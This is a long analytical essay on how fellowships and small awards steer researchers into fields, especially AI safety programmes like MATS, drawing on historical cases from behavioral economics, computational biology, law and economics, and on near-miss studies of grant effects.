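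Most simply, a fellowship gives people time. One alumnus valued being able to work for two months without thinking about food or logistics. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the winter at a software company gained the most research time, while those already doing unpaid alignment research mainly gained an income and better conditions. For research time, the extension probably matters more than the first three months, because a fellow can finish a paper during it. By the end of the Winter 2023–24 programme, more fellows saw funding as an obstacle than had at the start.

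Some people may benefit most from encouragement. A former participant in AI Safety Camp thought its main benefit had been a "hero licence", or enough reassurance from others to attempt ambitious work, and guessed that about a quarter of the people in the same camp had needed one. The same participant pointed out that rejection can discourage people, particularly those who are unsure of themselves. MATS tells unsuccessful applicants that they are welcome to reapply and that an earlier rejection won't count against them. But more than 2,000 applicants for summer 2026 did not get an offer, and those with the weakest ties to the field are probably the least likely to reapply.

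## Who decides the topic inside a programme: calls, mentors and relabelling

A fellowship gets someone into a field, but it usually doesn't let her choose her topic. In most mentored programmes, the mentor largely decides. A targeted call also shapes topics, though less directly, because applicants write proposals they think will fit its wording. A funder who cares what people study should therefore give at least as much thought to the mentors and the call as to the stipend.

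### Mentors first, fellows second

For its Winter 2023–24 programme, MATS chose its mentors and then picked fellows to suit them. It thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Donors' enthusiasm for particular mentors partly determined how many fellows MATS could afford, so even donors who read no applications had some influence over the topics. Money was short, and MATS gave places to the mentors it expected to use them best. An experienced mentor could get four fellows before a newer one got any.

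Mentors differ in how much choice of topic they give fellows. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows in that stream will work on projects that fit a mentor's current research. The stream led by Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland supports projects that apply singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Applicants need only a shallow familiarity with the theory, so a physicist or biologist could spend three months on an approach she would not have chosen herself. Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt discuss project ideas with their fellows, but someone who wanted to study a subject that interested neither mentor would presumably apply elsewhere.

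Applicants have some say, because they rank the streams they want. *Stream–applicant matching*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS's records, covers 108 people who accepted places for summer 2026. Of these, 37% joined their first choice and 61% joined one of their top three. Another 22% joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 17% joined one they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a list. For at least a fifth of the fellows, the offer probably influenced the topic more than their own preferences did, unless their lower choices were on much the same subject as their top ones.

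GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has given its fellows more freedom. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), fellows did a project "of their choice". The *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) replaced that phrase with "under expert guidance", which may be only a change of wording. In both years, some fellows moved into entirely new areas while others extended their previous work.

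### What the mentors offer

If mentors set the topics, the projects they advertise should show what newcomers to a field are being directed to work on. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentor streams from MATS, AI Safety Camp, Pivotal (a fellowship in London) and SPAR (a part-time remote programme), and labelled each entry by theme. Garg, who had been applying to such programmes, describes each project as a bet on a line of research.

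A count like this measures what mentors offer, which can differ from what fellows do, because one stream may take six people and another only one. A MATS stream can also contain several projects, while SPAR lists each project separately. SPAR had 137 projects in spring 2026 (SPAR, 2026), so pooled figures would mostly reflect its mentors unless the analyst weighted the programmes. The shares for different themes can add up to more than 100%, because a project can have several themes. For example, one SPAR project on detecting signs of deception inside a model is labelled "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability".

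In the Winter 2023–24 cohort, by MATS's count, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. MATS thought this was too much and looked for different mentors to change what its fellows worked on. It planned to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors and to support mentors in AI governance. The next programme, in summer 2024, had at least four governance mentors, according to MATS.

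The field was moving the same way. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts AI safety papers by subfield and finds that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares probably rest on very few papers, since 19 and 6 papers out of 34 would give 55.9% and 17.6%. The paper links the change to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers something new to attack and protect. Mentors were therefore responding to the technology as well as steering their fellows, so the whole shift can't be attributed to the fellowships.

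### Proposals that nobody writes

The wording of a call can also put people off applying. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that calls framed around technical topics discourage researchers from even drafting proposals on how people use and experience AI. Its examples are OpenAI's Superalignment grants and UK AISI's Alignment Project. It also argues that existing fellowships train junior researchers well but are too narrow in their methods.

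This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody records the proposals researchers decided not to write. The Alignment Project is also a debatable example, since AISI wrote questions for several disciplines and attracted economists who were new to the field. But an economist who builds mathematical models may see how her work fits such a call more easily than a sociologist who interviews users. A funder could check by showing a draft to ten researchers it hopes to attract and asking each what she would propose. If the sociologists have no answer, the funder should either rewrite the call or acknowledge that it doesn't want sociology proposals.

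### New names for old work

Researchers who apply may change their work to suit the funder, or change only how they describe it. Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities for *The art of getting funded*, when shrinking university budgets were making them more dependent on outside money. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funds and adapting their research to them. These strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest, and they affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was.

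Researchers who adapt to a funder often change their research as well as how they describe it, though the change may not be what the funder wanted. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems fit their agendas to the available programmes and also avoid risky projects. A call for bold work on a neglected problem could therefore attract the safest project that fits the description.

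Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, identifies four kinds of response: trying to change the funding environment, finding money in new ways, spending it in new ways, and adapting the content of the work. Changes in spending are easy to overlook. For example, Ines, the student who compresses image networks, could write an honest paper on human oversight and still spend most of the foundation's computing budget on compression.

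Scientists are also used to describing the same work differently to different people. Jane Calvert interviewed 49 researchers and policymakers in Britain and the United States about the term "basic research". The Science|Business article *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* reports that scientists could change their use of the term mid-sentence. They would promise relevance to industry in a grant proposal, then call the work pure research if someone asked how a company might use it.

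Nanotechnology is the best-known case of a label spreading faster than the research it first described. The word originally suggested building tiny machines atom by atom. With governments spending heavily on the subject, the chemist Mark Ratner said in *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003) that scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and using the name to make it sound more impressive. This is one expert's opinion, and he didn't estimate how much of the work had changed. A shared label can also be useful if it helps a chemist and a physicist notice that they are working on the same thing. But a funder who counted papers with "nano" in the title would have greatly overestimated how many people it had persuaded to change topic.

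To tell a changed project from a renamed one, a funder can compare the new work with what the researcher did before:

| What to compare | Sign of a real change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | She runs experiments that her old question did not need | A statistician may bring the same methods to a new problem |
| References | Her argument depends on papers she had never cited before | She can add a paragraph of citations she has hardly read |
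| Collaborators | She works with someone who already studies the problem | A well-known co-author may have contributed very little |

References are the easiest to count, but every new paper cites something new, so the funder needs a baseline. Suppose 40% of the references in a typical paper by Ines are new to her. If 45% are new in the paper the foundation paid for, she has probably renamed her project. If 85% are new, she has had to learn another literature. For a student with no earlier papers, the funder could use her supervisor's papers as the baseline, which would show whether she has moved away from the laboratory's usual work.

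Before paying, the foundation could ask Ines which planned experiment she would drop to make room for the new work. Relabelling wouldn't require her to drop anything, so if she can't name one, the award probably won't change much.

Relabelling is probably harder for fellows in a mentored programme, because the mentor helps set the project and sees the work every week. But mentors can also relabel projects. A professor who adds the word "alignment" to an existing project may get several months of a fellow's work, so programmes should check mentors' proposals in the same way.

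### Whether funders pick the right topics

Steering also does little good if the funder steers people toward the wrong problem. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested how well eight large funders had spotted biomedical topics that were about to grow. For each year Y from 2017 to 2022, Gracia took up to twenty topics that appeared in the most grants from each funder. If n is the number of papers on a topic in a year, the topic succeeded when

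n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1) and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

A topic succeeded if its number of papers tripled over four years and reached at least 100. It failed if the number fell by 30% or more. Gracia compared the funders' choices with random picks from the same pool of candidate topics, and with those of the software Gracia's company uses to produce the lists it sells.

| Who picked the topics | Succeeded | Failed |
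|---|---|---|
| Chance | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| NIH | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| NSF | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| ANR (France) | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| Wellcome (UK health charity) | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| UKRI (UK public funder) | 35.8% | 14.2% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| Gracia's software | 70.8% | 2.5% |

Only UKRI and the European Commission clearly did better than chance. Gracia warns that differences of less than about ten points are within the noise, and the true margin may be wider because the same topic can count in several years.

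The software's lead is much less impressive than it looks. Gracia developed it knowing which topics had succeeded, and the candidates came from the software's own pool, which is not public. Gracia also counted a funder's grant only if it contained a topic's exact name, and so missed grants that described the idea in other words or used a former name. Wellcome had funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, for instance, before biologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*. The software at first seemed to have spotted twenty topics before Wellcome funded them, but only six remained after Gracia checked for former names. Gracia has sealed six lists of predictions that will be a fairer test, but nobody can judge them until 2029 or 2030.

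NIH had funded 56 of the software's 63 successful topics before the software first listed them, typically by almost five years. But NIH funds so much research that it would be surprising if it had missed many, and a foundation with ten fellowships to give cannot fund every topic early.

Very early funding may also be less accurate. Of the topics Wellcome had first funded at least five years before the test date, 18.2% succeeded, compared with 28.6% of those first funded two to five years before and 31.9% of more recent ones. Gracia describes this gap as "not far from noise", and a second measure of earliness did not show the same steady pattern. Selection may explain some of the gap, because topics that took off soon after Wellcome's first grant might have left the pool of candidates by the test date, leaving those that were slower to take off.

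Growth is also an odd target for funders who look for problems that others wrongly ignore. A fashionable topic can triple without being useful, as Gracia says. In AI safety, money doesn't track attention closely. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists 323 events in 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026 and finds that money and attention tend to arrive years apart. The test gives funders little reason to trust their forecasts of which topics will take off, so a call that names one narrow topic should rest on an argument that the problem matters, preferably one that would hold even if nobody else worked on the problem.

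### Do a few mentors narrow the field?

In a young field, a few people's choices can affect a large share of the research. MATS worried in 2024 that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the whole field of AI safety. Its winter programme had about 60 fellows when the field had about 500 technical researchers. If half the fellows worked on interpretability, the programme put the equivalent of 6% of the field onto one kind of research. Most of the field's money also comes from one donor, so a mentor whose approach that donor dislikes may struggle to find support elsewhere.

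Older fields have had similar trouble. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* describes biomedical scientists who felt considerable pressure to adapt their research as funding became concentrated on fewer specialties, especially ones that interested private funders. The effect varied a good deal among scientists, and their perceptions don't establish how many changed topic.

Concentration is also risky because mentors change their minds. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind mentored in the Winter 2023–24 programme, where his fellows first took a separate month-long course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues announced that their team had moved over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer AI systems to problems that bear more directly on safety. Former fellows could still use much of what they had learned, but anyone who had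 built a research agenda around full reverse-engineering had lost some influential support.

One argument for letting mentors choose topics is that beginners are often bad at choosing problems. A newcomer with twelve weeks and no mentor's project might spend eight of them finding out that her question is too vague or was answered last year. A mentor can give her a question that fits the time, along with working code and colleagues who understand the results. Anthropic assigns its fellows to some of its highest-priority questions, and their published work includes Petri, a tool for testing how AI models behave, and research on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. It seems unlikely that many newcomers would have done equally well in four months on topics they chose themselves.

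The two arguments are compatible, because a programme can get the benefit of narrow projects without the harm of giving too many fellows the same one. Suppose a programme can support three approaches to a problem. One has a 60% chance of proving useful, the other two have a 40% chance each, and the chances are independent. If every fellow works on the first, the programme has a 60% chance of backing something useful. If the fellows are divided equally among all three, that chance rises to 1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6), or about 86%. Each approach would then get only a third of the people and might progress more slowly, so this works only if a small group can still accomplish something. It also requires a good mentor for each approach, and neglected approaches are likely to have the fewest mentors.

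A programme can also give people more freedom once they know enough to use it. MATS now offers a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year to pursue their own agendas largely independently, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, so letting one experienced researcher choose her own topic for a year costs more than supporting two newcomers on a mentor's topic for three months each.

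## What keeps people on the problem after the award ends

When an award runs out, the researcher needs someone else to pay her. A in the switching inequality falls to zero, so she will stay only if the new topic is worth more to her than anything she could move to. Her earlier move makes her a little more likely to stay, since she would incur a second switching cost by going back. But if nobody is hiring for work on the new topic, she may have to leave it however much she likes it.

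The number of newcomers a field can keep depends on how many posts open up:

openings per year = P × (g + d)

If a field has 500 posts, adds 10% more each year and loses 6% of its people, it has 80 openings a year, 50 from new posts and 30 from departures. If funders train 200 newcomers a year, at least 120 of them will have to wait or go elsewhere. Training 400 would give employers more choice, but it would add posts only if some of the newcomers started their own organisations.

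Journals and follow-on grants matter partly because they help people get and keep academic jobs. A hiring committee will hesitate to hire a candidate whose papers appeared only in venues it doesn't recognise. A new professor who can't get grants for one subject will usually switch to another.

### Behavioral economics

In the early 1980s Eric Wanner of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was looking for ways to support behavioral economics, which uses psychology to study how people make economic decisions. He asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman how a foundation could help. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman replied that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on the project. He said it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and advised Wanner to support economists who were willing to be influenced by psychology. Sloan's first grant in the area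 paid for the economist Richard Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver.

Wanner later became president of Russell Sage, which put $8.3 million into the field over roughly 25 years, or about $330,000 a year. Some of this went on small grants meant to encourage young investigators to enter the field, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *New Small Grants in Behavioral Economics*. The University of Akron's *Russell Sage Foundation* gives a lifetime limit of $7,500 for doctoral students and recent graduates, and many asked for less. Russell Sage Foundation's *Grants Database* lists a $447 award from 2000 for an experiment on happiness.

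The Russell Sage Foundation spent far more on bringing people together. Since 1994 it has run a summer institute every two years, originally two weeks long, where about 30 graduate students and young academics learn from leading researchers. The institute cost $130,916 in 2000, or around $4,400 a participant. The 2026 institute cost $199,998, according to the foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*. David Laibson, who attended as a young economist, has led the institute with Matthew Rabin since 2004.

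Most participants could also expect to compete for jobs in economics departments, and those jobs would exist with or without behavioral economics. *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) describes an older group of behavioral economists who lacked this advantage. These researchers, many of them followers of Herbert Simon or George Katona, had their own journal from 1972 and helped found a society in 1982, but remained marginal. The younger group around Kahneman and Thaler mostly avoided specialist journals and published in the leading general ones, which people hiring economists presumably read.

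Svorenčík and Truc call the two foundations' patronage crucial to the field's rapid rise, but they also give other reasons. The younger group kept the standard model of rational choice as a benchmark, which made its work easier for other economists to accept. It also arrived when economists were finding more results that the standard model couldn't explain and were becoming more open to experiments. Because the two groups differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much the money contributed.

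Participants rate the programme more highly. Colin Camerer of Caltech has called it "the best social-science investment any foundation has ever made", though he was one of the young researchers it supported. Russell Sage says that most leaders of the field have attended its institutes, but an institute that picks 30 promising students from a small field would include many of the field's future leaders even if the teaching had no effect.

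### Computational molecular biology

The Sloan Foundation tried more openly to redirect researchers when it joined the US Department of Energy in supporting computational molecular biology, which uses mathematics and computing to study genes and proteins. From 1995 they offered up to ten postdoctoral fellowships a year to people moving into the field from physics, mathematics, computer science and chemistry, according to Human Genome News' *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (2001). Each fellowship lasted up to two years. Assuming a fellow cost $50,000 a year, ten fellows would have cost $1 million over two years.

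Human Genome News' *Funding Opportunities* (1996) explains that fellows spent those years in a molecular biology laboratory, and IUCr's *Catalyzing career transitions to computational molecular biology* says they chose the laboratory themselves. This addressed one obstacle to staying in the field, which was that a biology department would be unlikely to hire a physicist who had published only physics. After two years in a laboratory, she might have a paper on genes and a biologist willing to recommend her.

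In 2002 Sloan added fellowships in computational and evolutionary molecular biology for young researchers nominated by senior colleagues, so those who had already moved into the field could compete for another award. Sloan ended these fellowships in 2021. The Sloan Foundation's *The Conclusion of the Sloan Research Fellowships* (2020) explains that they had served their purpose, because good research in molecular or evolutionary biology now almost always involves computing. People trained in the subject no longer needed a separate field because they could get jobs as biologists.

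Sloan also points to the distinguished careers of its first fellows, but it chose them for their promise. Historians seem to have written little about how much either fellowship contributed. Cheaper computers and the rapid growth of genetic data would have drawn mathematicians into biology anyway. The awards probably brought some of them in sooner, and the posts in biology departments let them stay.

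### Law and economics

Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, had the most money of the three. The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative American funder, spent more than $68 million on it between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. About $50 million supported work within law schools, and about $20 million went to individual research and special programmes, according to the same publisher's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*. The campaign was large, but it included many small awards.

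The Olin fellowships helped economics students take a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools, according to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran the fellowships and also trained law professors and federal judges in economics.

Olin meanwhile paid for professorships, research centres and a professional association. It started with the most prestigious law schools, expecting others to copy them, and by the end of the 1980s it had added programmes at Stanford, Columbia and six other universities. Graduates could therefore apply to law schools that Olin had never funded but that now wanted someone to teach the subject.

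Philanthropy Roundtable, an organisation for donors, thinks it "highly doubtful" that law and economics would have become established without the Olin Foundation. Teles gives more credit to other causes. Scholars at the University of Chicago had been developing the field since the 1940s, and there was a great deal of easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Students therefore had good reason to enter the field even without a fellowship.

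The best causal evidence concerns the judges. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared federal judges' decisions before and after they attended Manne's course, which trained almost half of the federal bench between 1976 and 1999. Ash and colleagues noted in a 2024 draft that Manne admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis, so selection by the organisers explains little of the result. After the course, judges used more economic language and decided economic cases more conservatively. But federal judges already have jobs for life, so a short course can have lasting effects on them without anyone having to create posts for them.

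Olin spent the last of its money in 2005, as its founder had wished. In Fortune's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008), the economist Robert Litan said the law and economics movement had lost its momentum and funding, and had become highly mathematical and hard to understand. But some of what Olin built has lasted. The foundation made a final gift of $3 million to Stanford's programme, which had awarded 369 research grants to faculty and students, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. The school's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* still advertises student fellowships and seminars.

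### Why the histories are encouraging

Muehlhauser studied several other fields for Open Philanthropy and concluded that the obvious ways of building a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, often work. In bioethics, philanthropists and other funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, much of it on two new research institutes. They were also lucky that demand for medical ethics teaching grew. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. The new courses needed teachers, and doctors had largely neglected the subject.

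The John A. Hartford Foundation did more to create demand for its field, geriatric medicine. It paid for training and research, and it also worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject and hire people who knew it. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, an average of about $800,000 each, so its success is weak evidence of what small awards could do on their own.

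These histories probably make field-building look easier than it is. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because good sources were available, but few people write histories of fields that never grew, and funders have little reason to commission them. He also spent much less time on most of the cases than on bioethics, and he describes his conclusions as impressions.

He did include two fields that grew very slowly: cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology in its original sense of building things atom by atom. Their central claims may be too doubtful to attract many scientists. But their advocates also courted the public before doing much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. According to a cryonicist's history, researchers who study the freezing of living tissue then kept people associated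 with cryonics out of their professional society and passed them over for promotion within it. Donors sustained both fields, but a student drawn in by a fellowship would have had trouble finding a job in a neighbouring field.

### Biomedicine after the budget doubled

A field with money, journals and thousands of posts can still train more people than it has posts for. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the NIH budget from $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*. Universities used the money to expand. The number of faculty with doctorates at American medical schools rose by 48% between 1993 and 2004, then fell by 1% over the next two years, as *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports.

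That change greatly reduced people's chances of getting a first faculty post, even though total faculty employment barely fell. Growth of 48% over 11 years is about 3.6% a year. If we assume that 3% of faculty also left each year, there were about 66 openings a year for every 1,000 posts. When employment began to shrink by 0.5% a year, openings fell to 25, a drop of more than half.

The length of a doctorate made this worse. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* explains that universities that wanted more researchers quickly had to hire people who already had doctorates, many of them from abroad. An American student who started a doctorate during the boom would often have finished after hiring had stalled. Established scientists still had a strong incentive to keep recruiting. *The writing on the wall* describes a loop in which competition for grants led institutions to hire more investigators,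 who brought in more trainees to do the work, who then added to the competition.

The number of graduate students in American biomedicine rose from about 46,500 in 1993 to almost 71,000 in 2012, according to *Shaping the Future of Research*. The share of life scientists with a tenure-track post five years after their doctorate fell from 17.3% in 1993 to 10.6% in 2010. The doubling of the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 can't explain all of this. Even among holders of a prestigious NIH fellowship who started in the early 1990s, only 27% had a tenured or tenure-track post after eight years.

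More of these fellows went into industry than into tenured academic research, so many of those without tenured research jobs were still doing useful research. NIH wants new treatments, and a scientist who develops one at a drug company still serves that goal. But if no industry works on a funder's problem, a fellow who moves to industry would stop working on it.

### Fellows and jobs in AI safety

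AI safety has far more newcomers in 2026 than it had a few years ago. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships this year and estimates that hundreds finish programmes in policy and governance.

The field had roughly 500 technical researchers in early 2024. If it now has 2,000 research posts, is growing by 30% a year and loses 10% of its people annually, it has only 800 openings a year. These assumptions are fairly generous guesses. To offer posts to 2,000 fellows in a year at the same rates, the field would already need 5,000 posts.

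The gap is smaller than this because many fellows don't need a job immediately. Some go back to a doctorate or start an organisation, and others, as Clay found, take another fellowship, so a count of fellows may include them twice. A second fellowship can be useful training or a way to wait for a job. A programme could find out which by asking applicants whether they looked for a job first and what happened.

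Good hiring data would settle much of this, but there is very little. Żurek knows of no high-quality estimate of the field's size since 2023, and nobody seems to publish how many posts fall vacant or how long they stay empty. She has heard that many openings for generalists, such as programme managers, attract hundreds of applicants but almost no suitable ones. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on one careers board called for skills in information security, which few AI safety programmes teach. Roughly 80% of alumni reportedly stay in the field, but Żurek doubts that this is typical of all fellowships, particularly short or remote ones.

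The worst shortages seem to be of people who could employ or supervise the fellows. Żurek lists senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations, along with grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. In late 2025, hiring managers told MATS that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Organisations with money to hire therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, which rules out most new fellows. A few larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

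Supervision also limits how many newcomers the field can take in. If 200 senior researchers can each supervise three juniors at a time, and a junior needs three years to become independent, the field has room for 200 new juniors a year. Doubling the number of fellowships would not change this, but 50 more supervisors would make room for another 50 juniors a year. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so some of those supervisors could come from outside AI safety. Fellowships are poorly suited to finding such managers because they select mainly for research skill.

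Żurek had been in the field for only four months when she wrote this and relied heavily on what MATS and a few grantmakers had published, though she checked it with more experienced people. The MATS interviews are more persuasive on employers' inability to absorb junior researchers than on the value of references, because MATS trains junior researchers and has no obvious interest in reporting this problem.

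### When AI agents do the junior work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, may further reduce the number of junior posts. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that how they worked had completely changed in three years and that they were starting to let agents build entire features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could recognise badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted it, and somebody then had to rewrite it.

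The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. When interviewed, they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but most of the technical ones thought people who could create new agendas would become more valuable within two years. MATS has not formally checked how accurate the predictions in its similar 2024 report were. AI agents have also improved considerably since the interviews, so the change may come sooner than employers expected.

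This is a problem for fellowships that mainly train people to carry out a mentor's experiments, and for employers, because people have usually developed judgement through several years of junior work. An organisation that gives all its junior work to agents will save money now but may have nobody to promote later. That matters less if agents soon learn to set research agendas too, because the field may then need fewer senior researchers. A funder starting a five-year doctoral fellowship today is betting that the field will still need them, which is a much larger risk than offering six months to an experienced engineer.

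### Moving to capabilities work

People who leave AI safety may also end up working against the funder's purpose. The skills a fellow learns, such as training and testing large models, are useful for making AI systems more powerful, and companies pay well for them. If safety research matters mostly because capabilities are advancing too fast, a programme that teaches these skills could do harm.

MATS's leaders reply that capabilities research is a much larger field, so one more person makes less difference there. If 20,000 people work on capabilities and 2,000 on safety, and a programme sends 80 fellows into safety and 20 into capabilities, the safety field grows by 4% and the capabilities field by 0.1%. MATS's leaders have put the ratio among their own alumni at about eight people in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Their 2024 survey was more favourable, with hardly anyone reporting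 work on capabilities, but by their argument even a ratio of eight to one helps safety far more than capabilities.

The reply works if the average person in each group matters about equally and job titles describe what people do. Critics especially doubt the second assumption. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer today and a better product, which may help a company build the next model sooner. Someone who develops such a method counts as a safety researcher in every survey. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship terms show that it would rather its fellows not take jobs at the leading AI companies, even in safety.

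The shortage of safety jobs makes it harder to keep people in the field after an award ends. A machine-learning student might finish a fellowship in March with a good paper but no offer from a safety team, and she may well have an offer from a company that wants faster models. A grant for another six months could keep her in safety research if a safety team expects to hire in the summer. If no team does, she will face the same choice in September.

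## Judging whether a programme changed anything

AI safety programmes mostly judge their success by how many alumni work in the field. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had defined success before a cohort began.

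Some of the headline figures are hard to interpret. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it says so only in recruitment posts.

Thomas-Walters could audit only what programmes publish, and some know more than they publish. ML4Good responded to the audit by releasing an assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome. BlueDot's older study of its 2022 course was much better evidence than its current headline figure. But neither organisation followed a group of applicants who did not get in. ML4Good now plans to do this for its next cohort. Most programmes could do the same, since they already have scores and email addresses for the many applicants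 they turn away.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 70. Eighteen months later, 85% of the fellows work in the field, compared with 40% of the rejected applicants. But the fellows had scored 80 on average and the rejected applicants 50, so some of that 45-percentage-point gap is a selection effect.

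A near-miss comparison would look only at people close to 70. But few people score exactly 69 or 71, and widening the range brings back the difference in ability. Regression discontinuity gets around this by using the pattern among applicants further from the line. The evaluator plots what happened to each person against her score, then fits one line to the people below the cut-off and another to those above it. If the two lines have the same slope, this amounts to estimating

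outcome = a + b(score − 70) + τW

where W is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else. In the example, say each extra point on the score goes with one more percentage point working in the field, so b is 1. The lower line reaches 60% at the cut-off and the upper line starts at 75%. The jump, τ, is 15 points, and that is the estimated effect of the fellowship. The other 30 points of the original gap come from the 30-point difference in average scores.

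Panels often depart from the scores. If they admit a few people below the cutoff and reject a few above it, crossing the cutoff might raise the chance of admission by 75 percentage points instead of 100. The evaluator then divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in admissions. A 12-point jump in outcomes would imply that the fellowship raised the chance of working in the field by 16 points (12 ÷ 0.75).

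The method fails if reviewers raise their favourites' scores from 69 to 70, because the people just above the cut-off will then differ from those just below. An unusually large number of applicants with exactly 70 would be a warning sign. The evaluator should also check that the two groups had similar records before they applied. Even when the method works, the estimate applies to people near the cut-off and is a poor guide to what the fellowship did for someone who scored 95.

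### What winning did for young scientists

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this method to everyone who sought one of these grants between 1980 and 2000. Winning led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression gave about the same answer, so unmeasured differences between winners and losers may not have mattered much here, but finding that out required both methods. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) found that, among people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008, a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

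The Dutch research council makes an unusually clean test possible because it funds strictly by score. Its early-career grant gives recent PhDs €250,000, which is near the upper limit for a small award. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

| | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
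| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years after applying | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the first grant. Yet Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant led the winners to publish more or gain more citations. The "Matthew effect" of the title means that early success brings later success, whether or not the winner's work is better.

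Part of the gap arose because near misses applied for the mid-career grant less often than winners did. A quarter of the near misses who applied won it. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept that success rate, about 15% of all near misses would have won, so their lower application rate explains perhaps a third of the gap. Any near-miss study measures the difference between winning and losing. If losing discourages people, some of that difference is harm to the losers that would not have happened without the competition.

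Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, suggest that losing can be good for scientists. They compared 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses among junior applicants for NIH's main research grant, which averages $1.3 million over five years, far more than a small award. The two groups' records before applying were indistinguishable on all 11 measures they checked. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who remained, 16.1% of the near misses' papers over the next five years were hits (the top 5% by citations), compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

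The near misses did better than the winners even after Wang and colleagues accounted for the weaker near misses having left. The researchers removed the least successful winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They concluded that failure had probably improved the people who persevered.

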